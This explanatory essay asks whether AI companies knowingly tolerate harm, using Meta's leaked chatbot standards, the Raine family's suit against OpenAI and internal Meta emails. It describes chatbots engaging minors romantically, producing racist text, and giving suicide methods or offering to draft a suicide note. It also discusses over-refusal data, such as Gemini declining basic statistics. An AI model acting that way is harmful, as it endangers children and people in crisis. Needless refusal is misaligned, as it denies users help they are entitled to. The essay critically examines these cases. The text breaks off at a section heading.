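# Whether AI companies knowingly tolerate harm: the evidence of leaked guidelines, court documents and insiders

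## What counts as deliberate tolerance, and which documents bear on it

Companies that run AI chatbots write content standards, internal rules on which answers are acceptable. In August 2025 Reuters described a leaked copy of Meta's standards, which allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passage an error.

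Meta and Senator Edward Markey have read that passage in opposite ways. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports Meta's position that its actual policies prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors, and that the passage came from the "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" its teams wrote while working through hypothetical cases. Markey wrote to the company that it "fundamentally has no regard for child safety", and part of his evidence was that Meta had left the rules in place until reporters found them. Both accounts could be partly right, because a large company can have a decent policy and also a terrible rule, and "error" can mean a typing mistake or a decision that somebody later regretted.

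Internal documents from other companies, especially OpenAI, are the subject of similar disputes. Resolving them depends on what people inside the company knew and chose, so it helps to lay out the possible states of mind first.

### From intent to honest mistake

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, contains four levels of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. An honest mistake can be a defense to all four. The table applies these levels to a chatbot company, using invented examples.

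| State of mind | What it means | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Intending harm | Someone wants the harm to happen | A manager has the chatbot encourage self-harm because he wants users to hurt themselves |
| Knowing it will occur | Nobody wants the harm, but someone is practically certain that it will follow | Engineers tell an executive that an update will make the chatbot give some users suicide methods, and she releases it for its other benefits |
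| Conscious disregard | Someone knows of a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway | Testers report that the chatbot sometimes slips into sexual role-play with 14-year-olds, and a manager launches it unchanged |
| Negligence | Nobody noticed the risk, though a careful company would have | Nobody tries the chatbot from a teenager's account before launch |
| Honest mistake | People took reasonable care and got a fact wrong | An age filter passes every sensible test and then fails because of an obscure fault |

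Most of the argument about AI companies is over where negligence ends and conscious disregard begins. The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Recklessness* (2022) treats the two as different in kind as well as in degree, because negligence can come from inadvertence or incompetence, while recklessness involves consciously choosing a course of action. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113* (2025), an instruction for elder abuse cases, a person acted recklessly if they knew that harm was highly probable and knowingly disregarded the risk.

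These two definitions don't quite match. A Massachusetts jury can also find recklessness where the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable company, even if nobody at the defendant company saw it. According to *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, judges have failed to interpret the concept precisely for two hundred years. So the word "reckless" in a complaint may imply less about what executives knew than an ordinary reader would assume.

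Under the *Model Penal Code*, being aware that a fact is highly probable also counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes it is false. An executive who strongly suspects that children are using a product for adults therefore gains little by not asking for the figures. The code excuses a mistake only if it removes the state of mind that the offense requires, and a careless mistake is still negligence. So even if one accepts Meta's word "erroneous", it remains unclear whether the error was innocent.

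### Three tests

Deliberate tolerance means that someone with authority knew of a harm, had a workable way to reduce it, and chose to let it continue, even if nobody wanted the harm. This excludes negligence and honest mistakes, because in those cases no one with authority knew of the harm.

The term isn't a legal one, but it has legal relatives. Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Torts*, argue that a reckless person must know two things: that the risk is serious, and that it would be relatively easy to avoid. (They also require callous indifference to the victims, which they think a court can usually infer from the knowledge.)

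The company has to have known about the harm in question before it made the decision. General awareness that chatbots sometimes misbehave proves very little, because everyone who builds them has it. A workable alternative is something the company could have done at the time that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

The choice must come from someone with authority because a company can know and decide things only through its people. A worried message from a junior tester shows only that the tester knew. California's statute on punitive damages (money awarded beyond compensation to punish especially bad conduct) has a similar requirement. In the text FindLaw reproduces, a corporation owes these damages only if the conscious disregard, or the approval of the misconduct, came from an officer, director or managing agent. The choice can be a decision to do nothing, provided that the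 question was put to the person with authority.

Harmful answers alone can't satisfy these tests. Education Week (2025) reported in August on a study in which ChatGPT produced a suicide letter for one apparent teenager and a restrictive diet plan for another with an eating disorder. The campaigner Imran Ahmed concluded that such answers were "deliberately designed features". OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express harmful thoughts to talk to a professional or a loved one, and that the chatbot provides links to crisis hotlines. A consistent pattern of harmful answers is decent evidence that the company should have known about them. But ChatGPT would give the same answers if nobody at OpenAI had tested for them, and Ahmed's conclusion doesn't account for that possibility.

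### Why accepting some risk is not proof

A company whose chatbot holds millions of conversations can be nearly certain that some of them will end badly. That kind of foresight isn't the same as intent, or every carmaker would intend road deaths. Henderson and Twerski give the example of a baseball player who knows that some of his foul balls will hit spectators over a long season, but doesn't intend to hit anyone with any given swing. They make the same point about products. Even well-designed ones injure people, and the legal question is whether the design struck a reasonable balance between risk and usefulness.

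Henderson and Twerski's harder case is an employer who permanently removes the safety guard from a machine to speed up production. Someone will almost certainly get hurt eventually. The two still decline to call the injury intended, although an Ohio court in 1993 thought intent was an open question on such facts. But under their account of recklessness, an employer who understood the danger and could easily have left the guard in place would probably be reckless. The chatbot equivalent would be switching off a working filter because users find it annoying.

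The batter and the employer differ largely in the cost of the precaution, and that cost can fall on people outside the original calculation. Perry (2024), in the Notre Dame Law Review, imagines a bus that could spare pedestrians $500 worth of risk by slowing down, at a cost of $50. It plainly should slow down. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay costs patients $480 in lost care, the full cost is $530 and slowing down does more harm than good.

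Chatbot safeguards have the same problem, because a rule strict enough to stop every harmful answer will also block useful ones, often for people with few other places to ask. Ms. Magazine's *Don't Let AI Become the New Sex Educator for Adolescents* raises concerns about chatbots in that role, but notes that teenagers turn to them because school programs face cuts and the chatbot feels private and free of judgment. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some participants preferred chatbots to healthcare professionals, and participants frequently made health decisions based only on the chatbot's information. This reliance is a reason to worry about both wrong answers and filters that block everything sexual.

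Questions from people in distress are harder still. In a 2025 study of how chatbots handle questions about suicide, reported by Coast Reporter, ChatGPT consistently answered questions about which type of rope, firearm or poison had the highest rate of completed suicide. Google's Gemini often declined to give even basic medical statistics, and McBain, who co-wrote the study, thought Google might have "gone overboard". The dilemma remains, though the models have since changed. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on how models should refuse, observes that a blunt refusal in a crisis may prevent direct harm and still fail the person who asked. Instructing models to refuse more supportively raised the quality of their refusals by 28.1% over a generic baseline, with a larger gain in how well they pointed people to outside help.

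It would be a mistake to conclude that companies face a fixed exchange rate between safety and usefulness. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models whose weights anyone can download. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Across the 21 models the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). These are four of their results on a benchmark of borderline requests:

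| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and was still unsafe about one time in nine. Qwen did well on both measures. The models are small, and the graders were other AI models, which disagreed considerably over what counted as harmful. Still, the figures suggest that more refusals don't necessarily mean a company cares more, and that a company doesn't have to accept a harmful chatbot to get a useful one.

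The workable alternative is often a more carefully drawn rule. The sample moderation policy in *X-Guard* (2025), a paper on automated content filters, expressly permits sex education and guidance on sexual health. Fox News, citing a Business Insider report, described guidelines that Meta's contractors were using by autumn 2025. The guidelines forbid any role-play that portrays a character under 18 but allow a general explanation of how grooming works.

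Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, wants companies to fix the way chatbots handle teenagers' mental health or disable such uses for teenagers. A company could reject that advice in good faith because some teenagers would then have nobody to talk to, or it could reject it because teenagers raise its usage figures. Outsiders could learn which reason was behind the decision only from the company's internal records.

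### What each kind of document can show

Content standards are the most direct evidence of choice, since somebody decided where to draw the line and, in a well-run company, somebody senior approved it. They are also evidence of knowledge, because anyone who writes a rule about a chatbot flirting with children has thought of the possibility. They don't show how often the chatbot produces such answers. Some companies, such as OpenAI with its Model Spec, publish their standards. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Meta's rulebook was confidential, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found understandable but frustrating, because he considers such documents among the best available guides to how these systems can be expected to behave.

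Instructions for contractors, the outside workers who write, rate and test chatbot answers under the company's rules, are closer to daily practice and show what the company was actually training for. They can also prove that an alternative was workable. Meta's later guidelines show that a ban on role-play with minors was workable, but they date from after the scandal and can't establish that anyone had considered such a rule before.

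Test reports are the best evidence of what a company knew, because they are dated. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful answers, can show that a danger existed before launch. An A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their usage, can also show that a safer version worked and how much it reduced usage. Neither kind of test proves that anyone with authority read the results.

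Meeting notes and emails are needed to show that a company tolerated harm deliberately. A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general against Meta has produced both, and DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries Reuters' account of them. In one email, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to a planned type of romantic chatbot, which is evidence of knowledge at a fairly senior level. A summary of a February 2024 meeting records that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". If the summary is accurate, someone had proposed a stricter approach and Zuckerberg wanted a looser one, which bears on whether Meta made a deliberate choice. But the summary is a note-taker's paraphrase, and none of the documents cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking and says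 that the same documents show him directing that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users.

### How the documents come out

Internal documents reach the public by three routes. One is a leak, in which someone passes material to a journalist, usually anonymously. Meta's content standards and the later contractor guidelines came out this way. Contractors sometimes talk without handing over documents. Smith (2025), in Fortune, relays what four of them told Business Insider about the personal details users share with Meta's chatbots.

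A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, a legislature, a court or the press, with legal protections that vary widely. Whistleblowers can explain what a document meant to the people who wrote it. A public resignation gives outsiders less information. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 with warnings about the risks. Their departures were evidence of serious disagreement, but they did not show that an executive knew of a particular harm and let it continue.

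The New Mexico emails came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Discovery can produce whole chains of correspondence, with dates and job titles, which are the kind of evidence needed to apply the tests of knowledge and authority. But the public first sees the pages that the plaintiff's lawyers chose to attach to a filing.

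## How written rules shape what a chatbot says

A leaked rulebook matters mostly because its rules indirectly affect what a chatbot tells people. Staff write the rules, contractors use them to judge sample answers, and the model learns a pattern from those judgments. A bad rule can do a lot of damage through this process, which can also fail to pass a good rule on to the model.

### From a draft to an answer

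The process usually starts with a policy team, which writes general rules and then adds worked examples, since two readers can disagree about what "sexualized" means. Lawyers, engineers and other departments read the draft and approve it. A bad rule is easiest to correct at this stage, because no model has been trained on it yet.

Contractors then judge answers by the approved rules. OpenAI explained in *How should AI systems behave* (2023) that it can't predict everything users will type, so it doesn't write instructions for every case. It gives its reviewers a few categories and asks them to rate possible answers to a range of sample prompts. Smith reported that Meta hires reviewers through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that supply such workers.

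Engineers use the ratings to train the chatbot. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict the score a reviewer would give an answer. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The chatbot never needs to process the rulebook itself. It picks up whatever tendencies raised its predicted scores, and those tendencies carry over to conversations no reviewer has seen.

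A bad example in the rulebook is worse than it looks. If contractors approve a flirtatious reply to a child, training removes a penalty from a whole class of similar replies, not just that one. The size of the effect depends on how many ratings relied on the example, which outsiders can't work out from the rulebook.

Some companies train models more directly on the written principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution", according to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow their makers' specifications. OpenAI was working on something similar when it published the first version of its rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2024). The exact wording probably matters more with these methods, because there is no contractor who might notice that an instruction is absurd.

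Testers then try prompts on the model and compare its answers with the rules. This can reveal that the model has failed to learn a good rule, but it's much less useful for catching a bad rule, since any answer the rules allow counts as a pass. The last layer is filters, which are separate programs that scan messages and block some of them. A filter can stop an answer that the rules permit, but only if somebody has made it stricter than the rules.

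Once the reviewing departments have approved a bad rule, the company mostly depends on someone to object, such as a contractor who questions an example, a tester who looks beyond the rulebook, or an outsider who sees what the chatbot produces. At Meta, a reporter's objection got the rule removed.

### What Meta's standards allowed

Meta's rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Reuters reported in Global News that it defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It applied to the Meta AI assistant and to the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

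eWeek reported in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* that a section of the standards dealt with users who describe themselves as children. Besides the "romantic or sensual" sentence, the standards let a chatbot describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness", and one approved reply complimented an eight-year-old's body. But they barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, and from describing a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable.

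Meta's AI products are open to users from the age of 13, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. It is therefore strange that the ban on sexualized description covered only children under 13, who officially couldn't use the products. Other rules may have protected teenage users, since Reuters quoted only parts of a long document.

Markey noticed that Meta repeatedly used children in its examples, even though it says it keeps them off its platforms. This isn't damning by itself, since children lie about their age and a sensible policy team would plan for that. But a team that planned for this also knew that a young child might be talking to the chatbot.

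The standards also combined bans with exceptions in other areas. They prohibited hate speech but let the chatbot "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". An approved example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The chatbot could also write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added a disclaimer that the claim was untrue. It couldn't give definitive medical, legal or financial advice with words like "I recommend".

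Evelyn Douek, who studies companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that she was puzzled by the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post something troubling and producing the material itself. Meta has spent two decades judging other people's posts, and the exceptions may exist because its staff carried those habits over to a product that does the writing.

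The rules on images drew fine distinctions. They had separate entries for three sexualized requests for pictures of Taylor Swift. Meta AI was to reject two of them outright. The third asked for a topless picture with her hands covering her breasts, and Meta AI could deflect it by showing her holding an enormous fish. The rules also allowed pictures of adults, "even the elderly", being punched or kicked, but not pictures of death or gore.

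The standards also contained a note that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Contractors need a minimum standard for deciding which answers are violations, and an answer that meets it can still be poor and score low on other ratings. So the standards are evidence that Meta told contractors in writing not to treat flirting with children as a violation, but not that Meta wanted its chatbots to flirt with them. If other parts of the training rewarded replies that users enjoyed, these rules would have done nothing to discourage the flirting.

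### Whether "erroneous" is a fair description

Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and told Reuters that conversations of this kind with children should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

This explanation has some merit. A department that approves 200 pages hasn't necessarily read every example, and a chief ethicist's name on the document doesn't prove that the ethicist saw the page about children. The passages are also hard to reconcile with the other limits in the standards and with the policy against sexualized role-play that Stone described. Meta removed them within weeks of first being asked about them and didn't try to defend them. It might have done so if it had considered the rule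 carefully and believed in it, although the prospect of bad publicity would also explain the quick removal.

But it's hard to believe the passages were a slip, because they include a general permission, a sample reply and a limit that specifies an age. Somebody thought about how far a chatbot should go in describing a child's appearance and wrote down the answer. Stone's appeal to Meta's other policies is also weaker than it seems, because contractors rate answers by the document in front of them. If a better policy existed elsewhere in the company, the model wouldn't have learned from it.

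Meta also had good reason to reread its rules four months before Reuters contacted the company, yet the passages were still there in August 2025. In April, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualized underage characters and engaged in sexual role-play open to all ages. ParentsTogether Action, a children's advocacy group, issued a warning about the chatbots at around the same time. Meta's staff had already argued about romantic chatbots in the emails that New Mexico obtained.

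Stone said that Meta was revising the document but hadn't yet changed the other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta had no comment on the examples about race, the British royal or violence, and it declined to provide the updated version. This suggests that the document was the company's working rulebook and that Meta regretted one section, since it could easily have disowned the whole document if it had been an unauthorized draft.

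An advocate quoted by Common Dreams went much further, calling the rules "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". But a rule that allows something doesn't establish an intent to normalize it.

Most plausibly, someone at Meta made a bad decision and three departments either missed it or accepted it. Missing it would be negligence, but if a senior reviewer read the passage and approved it, the case comes close to deliberate tolerance, because the danger was obvious and Meta could have written a flat ban instead.

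The drafts could settle which it was. In August 2025, Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft, redline and final version of the standards from Meta, and asked who approved them and how long they were in effect (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). A redline is a marked-up copy, so it could show when the notes were added and whether a reviewer questioned them. Fox News reported that Meta missed the first deadline, citing a technical issue, and then began to hand over documents.

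### The replacement rules

In late August Meta announced interim changes to its chatbot training. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* describes the changes as stricter protections that stopped the chatbots from engaging with teenagers on self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content.

According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the contractor guidelines that leaked that autumn bar romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. They also bar giving minors advice about romantic or intimate physical contact, and any content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. The chatbots may still give minors non-sexual advice about social problems.

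The cutoff at age 13 hasn't entirely disappeared. Fox News's summary includes a ban on sexualizing children under 13 "in any way", alongside a ban on role-play with any character under 18. But the second ban now covers much of what the old rule didn't prohibit.

Such a rule is harder to apply than to write, because the system needs the user's age or an estimate of it. Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflect Meta's policy against sexualized or romantic role-play involving minors, and that the company has other guardrails. This is consistent with his August account that the policy had always been sound, but also with Meta having tightened the policy after the scandal. Only dated internal versions could show which is true.

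### The Raine family's charge against OpenAI

Outsiders can make that kind of comparison for OpenAI, which publishes dated versions of its Model Spec. The February 2025 version shows that OpenAI was already using a public standard stricter than Meta's rules. *Model Spec* (2025) has the assistant refuse a request to argue that members of a religion belong in camps, and it makes no exception for demeaning statements that a user requests. It also prohibits sexual content involving minors in every context.

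The dispute about OpenAI's rules concerns suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint*, which added the allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its self-harm rules twice to keep users engaged.

The family alleges that guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. In May 2024, five days before it launched the GPT-4o model, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The family's lawyers say the amendment changes the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. If OpenAI did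 remove a working safeguard to raise usage, that would be about the clearest evidence of deliberate tolerance that written rules could provide.

The texts support part of this.

| Version | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Staying in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Nothing in the passage the family reproduces |
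| May 2024 Model Spec | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm", among the rules that users can't override | "Should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 Model Spec | The same ban, still at the highest level of authority | "Should never change or quit the conversation" |

### Checking the 2022 and 2024 rules

The 2022 guidelines are narrower than the family described. The assistant was supposed to answer with something like "I can't answer that" when a user requested inappropriate content, and the self-harm category covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A user who says they feel suicidal isn't obviously requesting such content. A contractor could have read the rule either way, but it doesn't clearly require ChatGPT to shut down every conversation about suicide.

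The family also says that the rule stayed in force until May 2024. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the July 2022 guidelines in December, so the July version may not match what reviewers used later. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive, empathic language. By that account, the move away from flat refusal came more than a year before GPT-4o. OpenAI published the post on the day the Raines sued, so it had an obvious motive to give this account, and its training records would be better evidence.

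In the May 2024 document, OpenAI does tell the assistant not to change or quit a conversation about mental health. The family calls this the "primary directive" and treats the ban on encouraging self-harm as secondary, which reverses the document's priorities. OpenAI divided its principles into objectives, rules and defaults. It put the ban among the rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and the advice on staying in the conversation among the defaults, which they can override. The sentence after that advice refers back to the ban.

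Ranking rules in writing doesn't guarantee that a model will resolve a conflict between them correctly, and the 2024 rules could conflict in surprising ways. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a user who wants to translate a request for drug-related information. The model complies because the instruction to help with such tasks takes precedence over the one to withhold hazardous information.

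Another reason not to treat May 8, 2024, as the day ChatGPT changed is that OpenAI wrote in the Model Spec, published that day, that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form. Parts of it, however, came from guidance already used in training. The instruction to stay in the conversation may have been in use before then, or OpenAI may have introduced it later.

### Checking the February 2025 rules

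The second alleged weakening is less well supported. *News Alert* (2025), the lawyers' summary of the amended complaint, wrongly says that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban on encouragement to taking care in risky situations and trying to prevent imminent harm. The ban is still there in the same words, as the lawyers concede in the complaint itself. OpenAI moved it to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations." "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" is a neighboring rule, with examples about gas leaks and unsteady scaffolding.

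Besides topics that call for caution, the new section covers illicit behavior, and its rule there has the assistant refuse outright to help someone build a bomb. The sample answer to a question about suicide methods is a sympathetic refusal that includes a crisis line. OpenAI marks an answer that lists methods as a violation.

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the move. In 2024 the ban on self-harm had shared a heading with the ban on helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought both rules were good but that OpenAI should separate them, since one needed to be much harder to get around. His commentary on the next version, *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, written when there was no lawsuit to consider, doesn't treat the ban as gone. It lists "Do not encourage self-harm" among the firm rules, apart from the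 guidance on mental health that users can adjust.

OpenAI's stated reasons were more general. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the revision as a commitment to customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. The company said it had drawn on outside feedback and on pilot studies with around 1,000 people. None of this mentions suicide, so it neither supports nor rebuts the family's theory about engagement.

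The complaint also reads OpenAI's rules loosely in places. The family quotes a passage in which OpenAI admits that the assistant might cause harm by following instructions, for example by providing self-harm instructions. The quotation stops before an exception for categories that "require refusal or extra caution", which was still in the version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated April 11, the day Adam died. The family also says that the rushed 2024 rules forbade ChatGPT to ask users what they intended, but the May 2024 version encouraged clarifying questions. The February 2025 rule on illicit behavior does ban asking about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

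Still, two changes in February 2025 support the family's case. The instruction that the assistant "should not" quit the conversation became "should never". Under the 2024 text, the assistant was to encourage people to seek support; under the new text, it was to "gently encourage" them to consider doing so, "when appropriate". OpenAI also added a requirement to always advise immediate help if someone is in imminent danger. But for a user whose crisis builds over months, the guidance had become somewhat weaker on seeking outside help and stricter about continuing the conversation.

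### Where the rule and the answers came apart

The answers described in the complaint would have broken every version of the rules. The family alleges that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025, before the February revision, and that it later offered to draft his suicide note. A ban on enabling self-harm covers both. If the logs are accurate, OpenAI had a decent written rule and the failure came later, in training, testing or filtering.

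The family takes OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-5, as a sign that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on that kind of test for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 percent when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several turns. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, so ChatGPT might offer a hotline at first but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later.

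The complaint makes a similar argument about filters. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation software gave the last image Adam uploaded, of a noose, a self-harm risk score of zero, and that OpenAI could automatically stop harmful conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted text, but chose not to do so for suicide. Leaving a working tool switched off would be a choice rather than a technical failure like missing an image, though stopping a conversation about suicide has risks that refusing to print song lyrics doesn't.

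This gives the family a better argument than the claim that OpenAI removed the ban. A rule against ever leaving the conversation pushes a distressed user toward long exchanges, where the safeguards were weakest. If someone senior at OpenAI understood this in February 2025 and wrote "never" anyway, that would be evidence of conscious disregard. The published documents don't establish that anyone did. OpenAI said it had learned of the weakness "over time", and the complaint leaves open whether the company found out before GPT-4o's launch or in the months afterward.

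The family also points to Adam's usage, which they say rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, while the share containing self-harm language went from 1.6 to 17 percent. They attribute the rise to the February change. But a teenager whose crisis was getting worse might have written more whatever the rules were, and we can't separate the two causes using one person's chats.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI should have gone back to "I can't answer that". The complaint cites a September 2025 open letter from clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it isn't human and can't provide the needed support, and that the user should contact someone they trust or a crisis line. That response is stricter than OpenAI's guidance and much more helpful than a flat refusal.

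OpenAI has since moved further from refusal as a general approach. Five days after the amended complaint, the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) replaced "refusal or extra caution" with "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that helps as far as it safely can. That same autumn, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* described the company's measures for suicide and self-harm as longstanding. It also said that OpenAI would add emotional reliance on the chatbot, which is central to the Raines' account, to its standard safety tests.

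### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied the allegations generally and disputed that ChatGPT caused the death, according to the news aggregator Particle.news in *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI also said the chat history shows ChatGPT directing Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, MLex reported in *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

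OpenAI also argues in its defense, as quoted by TechSpot, that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, since its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. Whatever its legal merits, this argument is odd given OpenAI's own Model Spec. The document gives detailed instructions for talking to people who say they want to kill themselves, so the company plainly expected such conversations.

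In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and said the original complaint had used selective portions of the chats that need more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the two changes to the Model Spec, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. He overstates those changes, but the public statement does not mention them.

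OpenAI's February 2025 guidance told the assistant to offer help and also never to leave the conversation, so the hundred referrals are what one would expect and don't settle the matter. ChatGPT could have followed both instructions each time and still kept a suicidal teenager talking for hours. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained why it changed "should not" to "never", or who approved the change.

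## When the chief executive decides against safety staff: Meta's companion chatbots

Nobody outside OpenAI knows who approved its change of wording. The New Mexico lawsuit against Meta, however, has produced messages with names and dates about the company's companion chatbots, which have a character and are built for friendship, role-play or romance. The messages became public on January 26, 2026. The state quotes them in a filing that alleges Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and "declined to impose reasonable guardrails".

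That allegation combines several decisions. Meta had to decide whether adults could have romances with underage characters, whether teenagers could have explicit or merely romantic conversations, and whether parents could switch the chatbots off. Zuckerberg seems to have sided with his safety staff on some of these and against them on others.

### The messages from early 2024

The table lists six items from the filing, as described by Reuters in a report carried by DZRH News. The last column shows which test for deliberate tolerance each item bears on: knowledge of the harm, a workable alternative, or a choice by someone with authority.

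| Date | Content | Writer | How the writer knew | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Objection to underage romantic characters for adults | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | First-hand, as his own judgment | Knowledge |
| January 2024 | Agreement with Sinha | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | First-hand, as her own judgment | Knowledge and alternative |
| February 2024 | Limits that Zuckerberg reportedly wanted | Employee whose name is redacted | Unclear whether Zuckerberg told the writer directly | Authority |
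| February 20, 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Not named | Unclear, though the writer may have attended | Authority and alternative |
| March 2024 | Failed push for parental controls | Two employees | First-hand about the push, second-hand about Zuckerberg | Alternative and, more weakly, authority |
| No date reported | Doubts about sexualized companions | Nick Clegg, head of global policy until early 2025 | First-hand, as his own judgment | Knowledge |

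Sinha wrote that he didn't think creating and marketing "U18 [under-18] romantic AI's for adults" was advisable or defensible. Davis replied that safety staff should push to block adults from creating such characters, because "it sexualizes minors". The exchange is very strong evidence of knowledge, because two people whose job was to notice this danger described it in writing around the time Meta released the chatbots.

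But in the lines Reuters quotes, Sinha and Davis objected to adults romancing a character who is a child, not to teenagers romancing a chatbot. According to the February message, Zuckerberg also believed that adults shouldn't be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes". So if the message is accurate, he didn't overrule them on the thing they had objected to.

He reportedly wanted looser limits for teenagers. In Reuters' paraphrase, companions were not to have sexually "explicit" conversations with "at least younger teens". That doesn't settle what was allowed with older teenagers, and it doesn't rule out non-explicit romance. Meta's leaked content standards set a similar limit.

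The meeting summary is the state's best evidence about Zuckerberg himself, but it's ambiguous. It records that he wanted a policy "less restrictive than proposed", presented in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship", that would "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex". The only example in the quoted passage concerns adults, and letting adults talk about sex needn't harm any child. We would need to see the proposal to know whether it also covered teenagers. If it did, the summary comes close to a record of deliberate tolerance of harm.

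The March messages are clearer about what staff wanted. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". GenAI is Meta's generative AI, the technology behind its chatbots. The writer appears to have taken part in the push, so this is good evidence that staff proposed letting parents turn GenAI off and that the product's leaders refused. It's weaker evidence about Zuckerberg, because the writer is repeating what those leaders said he had decided, and managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. The two employees also discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

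An off switch for parents is hard to dismiss as unworkable, since it leaves the product unchanged for everyone whose parents don't use it. But refusing one isn't the same as accepting harm to children. The messages as reported don't include a reason for the refusal. Meta might have thought that few parents would use the switch, or that protections applied to every teenager would do more good.

Clegg's email shows that doubts reached the top of the company. He was concerned that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". He also predicted a public backlash. The quoted lines are as much about Meta's reputation as about children, but anyone who read them would have known of the risk. Without a date, we can't tell whether he sent the email before or after the decisions in February and March.

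### Whether the state quoted selectively

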